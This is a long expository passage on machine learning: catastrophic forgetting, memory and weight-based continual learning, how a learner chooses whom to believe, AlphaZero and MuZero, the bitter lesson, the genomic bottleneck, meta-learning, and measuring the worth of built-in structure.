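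The same doubt applies to a machine's library, which may shorten the programs it came from without helping with anything else. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) therefore proposes measuring whether a primitive found in one family of tasks reappears, in the same role, in an unrelated family. In an experiment the paper describes, researchers took the internal pattern for one step of a route-planning problem and inserted it into a model that was solving competition mathematics. The model's answer then reliably used that step. The model could therefore use the step in a new subject when researchers supplied it, but a learner that builds on its own lessons would have to retrieve the step by itself.

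## Keeping what was taught and choosing whom to believe

The Minimalist Machine stored each new program under its own name, so it never lost an old one. Its teacher labeled every example correctly, so it didn't need to check whether its lessons were true. Most learners have neither advantage. A neural network stores everything it learns in the same weights, so a new lesson can damage an old one, and a learner outside the laboratory will sometimes be told things that are false.

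### Why a network overwrites its earlier lessons

Suppose a tiny network learns what the depot charges for parcels. It predicts the price by adding one weight if the parcel is heavy and another if it is going abroad. Both weights start at zero. In the first lesson, a heavy parcel going abroad costs $10. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so training raises them equally until each is 5.

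In the next lesson, a heavy parcel staying in the country costs $2. Only the weight for heaviness affects this prediction, so training lowers it from 5 to 2 and leaves the weight for going abroad at 5. The network now predicts the right price for the domestic parcel but predicts $7 instead of $10 for the first one. Weights of 2 and 8 would fit both lessons, but training on the domestic parcel alone can't produce them, because errors on that parcel don't change the weight for going abroad.

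Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, and researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting. *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (2026) measures it by teaching a model four tasks in one order and then in the reverse order. The model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) on the same task was 0.44 when it learned that task last and 2.12 when it learned it first. Pretraining reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it, according to work reviewed in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026).

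### Ways to prevent forgetting

Replay mixes old examples with new ones. If the network keeps alternating between the two parcels, its weights settle at 2 and 8.

A designer can instead penalize changes to the weights that mattered for earlier lessons. Both weights mattered equally for the first parcel, so the penalty pulls each back towards 5. If it pulls as hard as the new lesson does, the weight for heaviness stops at 3.5, and the network gets both prices wrong by $1.50.

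The system can also freeze the old weights and add a module, which here would subtract $3 from the price of domestic parcels only. Finally, it can leave the network unchanged and write the new price in a note.

| Remedy | Heavy, going abroad (should be $10) | Heavy, domestic (should be $2) | What the remedy needs |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | $7 | $2 | Nothing |
| Replay | $10 | $2 | Old examples, and time to retrain on them |
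| Protecting weights | $8.50 | $3.50 | A record of which weights mattered |
| Added module | $10 | $2 | A way to choose the right module |
| Written note | $10 | $2 | A way to find the note and apply it |

Replay may not need much old material. In the four-task experiment, the researchers also kept 64 prompts from each earlier task, without the answers, and trained the model to stay close to its earlier behavior on them. The loss on the first task fell from 2.12 to 0.41.

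Designers who use modules must decide what lessons should share. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) freezes a language model and learns small adjustments to its internal representations. Similar tasks share an adjustment, so that learning one can help with another, but each task also has a private adjustment that later tasks cannot overwrite. Keeping tasks completely separate would prevent interference, but it would also stop them from helping each other. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that plain training on one task after another can prepare a robot for new tasks better than methods designed to prevent forgetting, even though the robot forgets more of the earlier tasks.

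Notes can interfere with each other too. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns a rule for fixing one kind of programming error and saves it in a memory shared by all its tasks. The rule may then appear in the instructions for tasks where it does not apply.

### Writing lessons into the weights

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, 20 invented facts one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that required the model to state a fact or use it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

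When the model learned each fact from a single repeated statement, it could answer only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts after learning the twentieth. When it learned from 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it could answer 46%.

Whether the model remembered an old fact depended much more on how it learned later facts than on how it had learned the old one. In a further experiment, it learned one fact and then ten others. It could then answer 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact if it had learned the ten by repetition, and 44% to 48% if it had learned them from varied examples. Repetition also changed the model's weights more, which may be part of the reason.

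For many facts, the model got every question wrong after training by repetition. Yet it still assigned the original statements a higher probability than it had before learning them, and typically 69% of the increase remained. More than two-thirds of its wrong answers contained something from a fact taught later. The model may have kept these facts but lost access to them, although O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover them.

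Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had more success by using a model as its own teacher in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). One copy of the model, the teacher, is given a question and an expert's answer. Another copy, the student, gets only the question and writes its own answer. Training then moves the student's prediction of each word towards the teacher's. Because the teacher is the same model with the expert's answer added, its answers stay fairly close to what the student would have written.

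With this method, a model learned to answer science questions, then to use software tools, then to answer medical questions, without getting worse at the earlier skills. Under ordinary training on the experts' answers, each skill declined once training on the next began. The method also taught the model about natural disasters that had happened after its pretraining. The model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly and 98% of indirect questions, compared with 80% of each after ordinary training. The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training and four times as long. It also depends on in-context learning, since the teacher has to make good use of the hint. A smaller model did worse with this method than with ordinary training.

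A related method did badly over a longer course. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. The teacher was given feedback on the model's attempts. The model's mathematics score rose from 33% to 56% but fell back to 34% by the end of the course, and its tool-use score fell from 49% to 10%. A method that used only rewards raised the mathematics score less at first, to 45%, but the model finished the course better than it had started in every subject. The paper links the forgetting to larger changes in the weights. Because each reward carries so little information, training on rewards may also disturb less of what a model has already learned.

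### How deployed systems remember

Companies mostly avoid forgetting by not changing a model's weights after release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes memory features as already in wide use and weight changes after deployment as still a subject of research. For example, when ChatGPT recalls a user's name, it looks the name up, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains. Freezing the weights also means that people use the same model its developer tested. Engram, a start-up whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, aims instead to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights.

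Written memory can help. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave language models 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, four times each. The models could always search about 700 policy documents, and after each attempt they wrote a short rule for next time. When told only whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large eventually succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without a memory. When it also saw the correct actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 25% to 40%. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Because the same tasks came back, the experiment mainly tests whether a model can reuse a correction.

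A simple memory can work better than an elaborate one. In *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), the best system kept its whole history in its input and achieved 25% of the improvement possible through experience. The same model achieved 18% when it managed its own notepad. ACE, a dedicated memory system, achieved 9% and cost the most, at $62.80 per run.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on realistic office work. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and later levels build on earlier ones. The agents kept their notes, but their weights were frozen. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 48% of the levels and finished all five in 23% of the tasks. These scores also depend on how well an agent could already do the work, so they don't measure learning alone.

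### Whether a note counts as learning

Giving a model a note to consult changes the combined system of model and note, but not the model itself. Whether that system has learned depends on what it can now do. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that storing experience is not enough, and that the agent must also retain it, adapt it and transfer it to new situations.

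Suppose someone tells an assistant that the office closes at noon on Fridays. A week and many other lessons later, in a new conversation, an examiner could test three things:

- Delayed recall: when does the office close on Fridays?
- Transfer: how many hours is it open that day if it opens at half past eight?
- Use without a prompt: when asked to arrange a Friday delivery, does the assistant avoid the afternoon, although nobody has mentioned closing times or told it to check its notes?

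A note that the assistant consults only when told to would fail the last of these. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* presents a benchmark, ImprintBench, that tests many of the same things, including whether a system brings up a fact that is only implicitly relevant and whether it gives up outdated beliefs.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gives the best direct comparison of notes and weights. A learner sees each of 25 ARC puzzles eight times, with gaps in between and a new grid every time. It receives a penalty for each wrong answer and for each example it asks to see. *Continual-ARC* then freezes the learner and tests it on new grids from those 25 puzzles and on 100 puzzles it has never seen. The table shows how much lower the penalty was on each test for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, than when it kept nothing from before.

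| What the learner kept | Saving on familiar puzzles | Saving on new puzzles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Notes it chose to write itself | −1% | −1% |
| Copies of the examples it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| Notes by a stronger model, with expert guidance for both | 34% | None measurable |
| A program for each puzzle | 65% | 3% |
| Weights trained to imitate the stronger model | 57% | 29% |

Notes could therefore support delayed recall, but only what was trained into the weights carried over to new puzzles. The training partly taught the model how to operate the harness, since the untrained model solved 18 of the new puzzles with the harness and 31 without it. But the trained model solved about 50, so it had learned more than how to operate the harness.

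The stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, had trouble using its own notes without a prompt. It wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness showed it only six notes at a time and chose them before the next puzzle was known. The right rule was among them on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle came back. Explicit guidance to save and reuse programs raised the model's saving on familiar puzzles to 74%, but still made no clear difference on new ones.

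Notes should count as learning when the whole system passes such tests, but these systems passed only some of them. Most of the experiment used fairly small models, and stronger models might write notes that transfer better.

### Belief choice and belief verification

A learner with a perfect memory will remember everything false that it accepts. Valiant points out that the definition of educability includes no ability to check whether what a system hears is true, and calls this a fundamental vulnerability. Turing's child machine had an extreme form of this vulnerability, because it treated everything its teacher said as well-established fact.

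Valiant distinguishes two ways a learner can evaluate a statement. In belief choice, the learner judges the statement by its source or by how well it fits what the learner already believes. In belief verification, the learner checks the statement against the world.

Suppose someone tells the counting learner that 7 and 5 make 13. Belief choice includes judging the source, by checking whether this person has been right before, and judging whether the statement fits what the learner already believes. For example, it may remember that 7 and 4 make 11 and notice that one more should make 12. If it counts out seven stones and five stones and then counts them all, it is verifying the statement. A learner can also verify a belief against examples it remembers, or combine the belief with others and see whether they lead to a contradiction in a known case.

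Verifying a claim is more reliable than trusting its source, but often impractical. Valiant gives the example of a student of quantum mechanics, who can't repeat all the experiments behind the theory. Most of education therefore has to depend on trust. Trust can also go badly wrong. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, most participants followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks.

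Children choose whom to believe from an early age. In experiments that Valiant cites from a 2012 book by psychologist Paul Harris, two adults give a child different names for an unfamiliar object. Children generally believe someone they are close to, such as a parent, over a stranger. Up to age three, they do so even if that person has previously used names the child knew were wrong. By age five, they prefer a relative stranger who has been more accurate. When both adults are strangers with similar records, children tend to believe the one who is culturally closer to them, for example in accent. Accent is a poor guide to whether someone knows the name of an object, so designers have reason not to copy all of these preferences.

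### Believing too much or too little

Suppose a learner asks 100 yes/no questions whose answers it can't check. Each of its teachers is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows what the learner can expect to believe afterwards.

| Policy | True beliefs | False beliefs | No belief |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Believe one teacher | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Believe two teachers if they agree | 81 | 1 | 18 |
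| Believe three teachers if they all agree | 73 | 0.1 | 27 |
| Believe nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Adding a second teacher removes nine-tenths of the false beliefs but also a tenth of the true ones. Adding a third removes far fewer false beliefs and almost as many true ones. This works only if the teachers are independent, because two who learned from the same textbook will agree on its mistakes.

Language models can err in both directions. Most of the facts that O'Neill and colleagues invented contradict what a model has learned about the world. Qwen3-4B's answers matched these facts on 4% of questions when it had not seen them, and on 91% when the relevant fact was in its prompt. This doesn't show that the model believed them, since it could have given the same answers while only pretending they were true. But a teacher can evidently get a model to base its answers on a false statement.

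Asawa and colleagues found the opposite problem. In one of their tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of the data change format, so part of what the system has learned is no longer true. The researchers often saw systems keep early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. A model may therefore be slow to give up its own conclusions even if it readily accepts statements in its prompt.

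The better a system retains what it was taught, the more important it is that it can revise it. Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *Requirements for General Intelligence*, consider a system that helps direct air traffic, where the rules can change from one day to the next. New lessons should not accidentally erase old ones, but the system should adapt almost immediately if a controller tells it that the minimum distance between aircraft has changed.

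Tablan and colleagues built a detailed acceptance policy into their banking agent. The agent could save nothing during a conversation, so a confident mistake could not enter its memory before the result was known. If it failed and received no correction, it could record only what to avoid, because it had no evidence of what would have worked. The bank's documents took priority over its memory when the two disagreed. The agent was not supposed to contradict or weaken a verified rule, except when merging rules for nearly identical situations. This restriction could do harm at a bank that changed its policies. The feedback in the experiment was always correct, so the results don't show how well the policy would protect the agent from a bad teacher.

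### Which parts of the policy can be taught

If a learner believed nobody, telling it to be more trusting would not work, because it would reject that advice too. A learner must therefore be somewhat willing to accept statements before it can learn from explicit instruction, but this willingness need not be innate. Turing planned to use rewards and punishments to train his machine to obey orders, and a learner could likewise discover that acting on a teacher's words usually brings rewards.

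The learner must also be able to tell its teachers apart, notice when two beliefs conflict, and compare a belief with what it observes. It helps if the learner remembers who taught it what, because a system that labels its notes by teacher can delete everything it learned from one who turns out to be unreliable. Lessons stored in a network's weights have no such labels, and later training may hide a false belief without removing it.

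With this much in place, teaching can supply much of the rest, such as which sources have good records and how to run a fair experiment. Valiant thinks education can influence both belief choice and belief verification, but says little is known about how much. Children's policy on whom to believe changes between ages three and five, so it is not fixed at birth, but the change could come from growing up rather than from teaching.

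A designer may want to fix part of the policy so that teaching can't change it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, warns that if a model updated its weights after every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training. If a learner can revise any of its rules about trust, a liar could similarly start by persuading it to drop them. The banking agent's software enforced the ban on saving anything during a conversation, so no customer could talk the agent out of it.

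## Choosing between hand design, outer search and more data

A designer who knows what structure a learner needs can write it in by hand, as the banking agent's programmers did with its rule about saving notes. The designer can also use outer search, a slow process, such as evolution, that tries many starting states and keeps those from which learners do well. A third option is to leave the structure out and let the learner acquire it from more data.

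### What AlphaZero started with

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and easily beat versions that had learned from human games. DeepMind called its paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* and wrote that the program started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in much the same way.

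Marcus objected that the programmers had built in a good deal:

- the rules of the game and the layout of the board
- tree search, a procedure for looking ahead through moves, replies and replies to those
- convolutional layers, which recognize a pattern of stones wherever it appears on the board
- in AlphaGo Zero, the symmetries of Go, in which a position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects the board.

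DeepMind left the symmetries out for chess, where pawns move in only one direction. Marcus pointed out that people had to know both Go and chess to make that choice.

DeepMind and Marcus were partly talking about different things. DeepMind meant that nobody had shown AlphaZero human games or taught it strategy, and its paper acknowledged that the program was given the basic rules. Marcus was counting everything in place before the first game, including algorithms and forms of representation. AlphaZero was not a blank slate by his standard, which is the one that matters to someone building a learner.

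Marcus also thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it really took the human knowledge out. Two years later, it took out most of the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe MuZero, which looks ahead using three learned functions:

1. The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state.
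2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. The third takes a hidden state and predicts which moves are good and who will win.

Training adjusts all three together to make the predicted moves, results and rewards accurate. The hidden state doesn't have to look like a board, so MuZero can represent the game in whatever way helps it predict.

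| Component | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| What a move does, during look-ahead | Built in | Learned |
| Which moves are legal, during look-ahead | Built in | Learned |
| When the game is over, during look-ahead | Built in | Learned |
| Which moves are legal in the actual position | Built in | Built in |
| Tree search | Built in | Built in |
| Convolutional layers | Built in | Built in |
| A grid that encodes the board | Built in | Built in |

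MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and played Go slightly better. The same algorithm set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games. Marcus had expected a system for both board games and video games to need more innate machinery than a system for either alone.

He was therefore wrong about the rules, but MuZero is not evidence against his claims about tree search or convolution. Learning the rules also took a lot of training. MuZero trained on each board game for a million steps, with 2,048 positions in each step, although the rules of Go fit on a page. DeepMind still had good reason to have MuZero learn them, because nobody can write down the rules for most of the situations in which a robot or an assistant has to plan.

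### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that designers should nearly always make this trade. Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), described a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build in what they know about a subject, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes theirs.

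Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that, because the world is endlessly complex, designers should stop building in ideas about space, objects or other agents and build in only methods for discovering such things, chiefly search and learning.

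The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that people still supply human knowledge, but now do so by designing the network's architecture and training and by labeling millions of pictures. In one of his examples, a network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognize red in different kinds of light. Engineers could build in that ability or collect enough labeled pictures to teach it, but Brooks regarded both as ways of building in knowledge.

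Brooks wanted designers to compare total costs, including computing, electricity and human effort. He noted that a self-driving car's computing needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He also warned that computer chips were improving more slowly, which cast doubt on Sutton's assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper.

Results since then have mostly supported Sutton. Companies kept adding computation, and the resulting language models learned grammar and much of core knowledge without anyone writing either into them. But Sutton accepts that built-in structure helps in the short term, and he lists convolution among the few things that modern vision systems keep.

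His argument is also about computation, which can't always replace data. A program can use computation to generate new games of Go by playing itself, but it can't generate new recordings of a language with 50 living speakers or more hours of a robot handling real dishes. Where data are scarce and computation can't produce more, the general method may never become the better choice.

### What a genome can hold

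Evolution has given animals built-in structure through outer search, and most of what it passes on has to fit in the genome. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behavior comes from this inheritance rather than from clever learning. For example, a colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow.

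The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of all the connections would take

10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could hold the whole wiring diagram many times over.

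A human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of connections. Such rules can be very short. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbors" is enough to wire a grid of any size, although such a grid wouldn't be capable of much. Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the limit on what can pass from one generation to the next.

The 0.75 gigabytes is only an upper bound on the innate information in the genome. The same DNA also specifies the liver and the skeleton, and much of it has no known function. Genome size is also a poor guide to what an animal knows at birth, since one lungfish species has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours.

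But a limit of 0.75 gigabytes still leaves room for nearly 190 million weights at 32 bits each, about 18 times as many as in the smallest network that Lee and colleagues taught to add. The genome argument rules out a brain specified connection by connection, but it doesn't show how much people know at birth.

### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested how well a small "genome" can specify a much larger network. They gave every unit in the large network a binary label. The genome was itself a network that took the labels of two units and returned the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produced the whole large network.

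They trained the two networks together in repeated rounds. In each round, the large network trained on its task for a while, the small one learned to reproduce the resulting weights, and its imperfect copy became the large network's starting point for the next round. The researchers then tested large networks using weights generated by the small network, with no further training.

| Task | Compression | Score without further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
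|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on all of these. On the video game BeamRider, performance remained excellent with the network compressed about 3,500-fold. These figures are far below the 600,000-fold compression that a human brain seems to need. The method also lets each generation pass on what it learned through practice, which the researchers acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.

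The compressed networks started with higher scores but did not learn any faster. When the researchers shifted the learning curves for the photographs sideways to allow for this difference, the curves matched those of networks with random starting weights. A network can therefore start out skilled without being any more teachable, like the learner that already knew the zib rule and so scored high but gained little from the lesson.

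The inherited structure helped with some new tasks and hindered others. A genome trained on handwritten digits made a network slightly slower at learning to recognize clothes, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. A genome trained on the photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, although the genome was 92 times smaller. The benefit came from the network's early layers, which probably detect features common to most images. Inheriting only the last two layers slowed learning.

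Compression also seems to have removed some undesirable behaviors. An ordinary network controlling a simulated cheetah often learned to move forward by tumbling or sliding on its back. Networks from a compressed genome ran normally, and they adapted much faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to networks with memory. In that study, networks with far more compressible weights matched directly trained networks on two tasks.

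### Searching for a state that learns quickly

The genome experiments selected for skill at the start. A designer who wants a teachable system can make the outer search select for skill after a lesson instead. This is meta-learning, or learning to learn. In a common version called MAML, which McCoy and Griffiths used to distill a preference for simple languages, each round trains a copy of the network and then adjusts the original starting weights, θ:

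θ′ = θ − α∇L_lesson(θ)

θ ← θ − β∇L_new(θ′)

θ′ is the copy's weights after a short lesson, L_lesson is the error on the lesson's examples, and L_new is the error on new examples of the same task. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which changing θ would raise the error fastest, and α and β set how far the weights move.

Suppose each depot charges a flat price per parcel, and prices range from $4 to $8 across depots, with an average of $6. A learner's single weight is its guess at the price, and one lesson moves the guess halfway to the depot's actual price. If the learner starts at 0 and the depot charges $8, it will guess $4 after the lesson. If it starts at 6, it will guess $7. The outer search gradually moves the starting weight to 6, where the guess after one lesson is closest to the actual price on average.

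A real network has many weights, so the search can also influence which way they move during a lesson. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) studied this with MAML in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*. In their simplest set of tasks, a network had to produce sequences that alternate between two numbers below 100, such as "5 42 5 42". They scored each network from 0 to 1 on how closely its sequences matched the correct ones.

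Transformers with random starting weights scored 0.062 after five updates on 100 examples each, while meta-learned transformers scored 1.00 after one update. Networks given ordinary pretraining on the same data scored below 0.1 after a short lesson, so the difference between them and the meta-learned transformers came from what the training rewarded.

The researchers then found that they could do arithmetic with the lessons. They took all the weights of a network that had learned "1 5", added those of one that had learned "2 6", and subtracted those of one that had learned "2 5". The result was a network that produced "1 6", although nobody had trained it to. This would happen if each lesson changed the weights by one amount for the first number and another for the second:

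(u₁ + v₅) + (u₂ + v₆) − (u₂ + v₅) = u₁ + v₆

The shared starting weights cancel in the same way, leaving one copy. The new networks scored 1.00 on average over 100 such sums and ten meta-learned starting points.

This arithmetic failed when the lessons began from different meta-learned starting points, so each search had found its own arrangement. It was also less exact for harder tasks. When the networks had to learn whether each number appeared an odd or even number of times, the best kind of sum gave transformers an average of 0.79. Tenenbaum and McCoy have not shown that the arrangement causes the fast learning, and their tasks are tiny. But the results suggest that a learner can have the equivalent of separate slots for two numbers without a designer building them in.

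### A plan to search for a whole learner

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) want to use outer search to produce a complete learner. They complain that today's systems depend on engineers to choose the data, the order of training and when to switch between kinds of learning. Their proposed learner, which has three parts, would make these decisions itself.

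System A learns by observation. It hides part of what it has seen or heard, predicts the hidden part from the rest, and adjusts its weights to minimize the average error. V-JEPA, which learned some physics from video, works this way.

System B learns by action. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, that maximizes its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later.

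System M controls Systems A and B. It monitors signals such as surprise, uncertainty and low energy, directs data between parts of the system, and controls which parts learn. If System A is making large errors, for instance, System M might have System B explore. It could also replay old experiences from memory. Some of its signals come from the teacher. When someone points, makes eye contact or uses a commanding tone, System M would mark what comes next as important, and could weight it by how reliable it rates that person.

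System M is hardwired, so it doesn't change during the learner's life. Dupoux and colleagues admit that this may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school. They answer that a fixed controller can still allow learning from instruction and imagination, much as the fixed control in Turing's computer can run any program.

A two-level search would find the starting states. A set of numbers, φ, serves as the genome and specifies System M and the initial states of A and B. In the inner loop, M controls A and B as they learn from an environment. In the outer loop, a fitness function scores the learner over its whole life, and the search changes φ to improve that score. The designers would write only the fitness function and the environments by hand.

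The plan is consistent with LeCun's rejection of Marcus's ten candidates, since System A would still learn about objects and causes. But it gives the learner a complex built-in controller, with detectors for things like direct gaze, looming objects and heights.

Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would require a lot of computation. Each simulated life gives the outer loop only one data point, so the search would need millions of lives, each with millions of data points of its own. If one life took an hour to simulate, a million would take 114 years on one machine, or six weeks on 1,000 machines. A rich simulation of a childhood would take much longer than an hour. The researchers suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied, but they think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

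Nobody has built the full system, so there are no results to judge it by. The smaller experiments suggest that its success would depend heavily on the fitness function. If the function mostly rewards skill early in life, the search may produce learners that are born competent but learn no faster than before. To favor faster learning, the function would have to reward what learners can do after new lessons.

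### How the value of built-in structure changes with data

The vision transformer is the classic example of data replacing built-in structure. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained convolutional networks and transformers on different numbers of photographs. The convolutional networks did better with 9 million photographs, but the transformers did better with 90 million. Goldblum and colleagues later saw a similar reversal between smaller datasets.

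Convolution still works on large datasets, despite the reversal. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained modern convolutional networks on about 4 billion images. The networks did as well as transformers trained with a similar amount of computation. The result of the earlier comparison depended partly on which convolutional networks the transformers were compared with.

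Equivariance is another kind of built-in structure. If the input to an equivariant network rotates, the output is guaranteed to rotate in the same way, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024), Johann Brehmer and colleagues trained transformers with and without this property to predict how solid objects move and interact. The equivariant ones needed less data, but the others could catch up if they trained for long enough on rotated copies of the examples. With equal computing budgets, though, the equivariant transformers did better at every budget tested. A designer might therefore keep equivariance when computation is limited, but could replace it with training on rotated examples when only data is scarce.

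Language models may also benefit from more specialized structure. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed the activation functions of small transformers. An activation function is the curve that determines how strongly a unit responds to its total input, and engineers usually choose a standard one. The researchers let training shape two curves for a particular dataset, then froze them and trained new models from scratch. The new models inherited only the 128 numbers that define the curves.

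The tuned curves helped on all seven datasets, which included web text, children's stories, computer code and mathematics problems. Curves tuned on ordinary language usually helped with code as well. Curves tuned on mathematics made models worse at language, and most didn't work well for other types of mathematics problem. Curves tuned on text whose words had been shuffled worked very poorly, so the useful ones must have captured something about word order, not just word frequency.

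Built-in structure helped more when less of the model could be trained. On a set of mathematics problems, tuned curves raised a fully trained four-layer model's score only from 86.2% to 87.0%. When the researchers froze nearly all the model's weights at their random starting values, tuned curves raised its score from 22.3% to 39.5%.

Teney and colleagues trained more than 6,000 models, but the largest had only 120 million weights. The advantage on mathematics persisted with somewhat more data and deeper models. It is still unknown whether it would hold in a model thousands of times larger, and the vision results are a reason for caution.

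### Finding where the learning curves cross

A designer can measure what a component is worth by removing it:

1. Build two versions of the learner that differ only in that component. Where possible, replace it with something more general of the same size, such as ordinary layers in place of convolutional ones.
2. Train both on increasing amounts of data, several times each from different random starts, and choose the best training settings for each version separately.
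3. Plot the error on new cases against the number of examples.
4. See whether the curves meet, cross or level off at different heights.
5. Repeat with computation in place of data on the horizontal axis.
6. To judge whether the component makes the learner more teachable, plot the gain from a lesson too, as in the zib test.

Suppose a designer tests a component of a parcel sorter and finds that these invented formulas fit the errors after n examples:

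With the component: 8% + 120%/√n

Without it: 4% + 600%/√n

The first number in each formula is the approximation error, which more data can't reduce, and the rest is estimation error.

| Examples | Error with the component | Error without it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 11.8% | 23.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| 14,400 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 | 8.4% | 5.9% |

The curves cross at 14,400 examples. Below that number, the component saves data. The sorter without it would need about 5,900 examples to do as well as the sorter with it does on 1,000. Above 14,400, the component makes the sorter perform worse, perhaps because it rules out exceptions that the depot makes. A designer who will only ever have 5,000 examples should keep the component, and one who expects 100,000 should remove it or turn it into a preference that data can override.

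A system with less built in does not always catch up when given more training. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training on the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* with a standard method that doesn't look ahead, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. The version without search learned more slowly and leveled off at a much lower score. More training of the same kind would probably not have made up for the missing search.

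A designer who tries hundreds of variants of a component and reports the best may have found one that did well by luck. Teney and colleagues guarded against this by also training the standard model from many random starts, which gave it a similar number of chances to do well by luck. A fair comparison also counts the engineer's time or the computing for an outer search that went into finding the component.

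Removing components one at a time can also mislead. If a network has convolution and also trains on shifted copies of every image, removing either may do little harm because the other largely makes up for it. Marcus adds that a design stripped down for one kind of task may not be enough for another. AlphaZero's components worked for games in which both players can see everything, but this didn't show whether they would work for poker.
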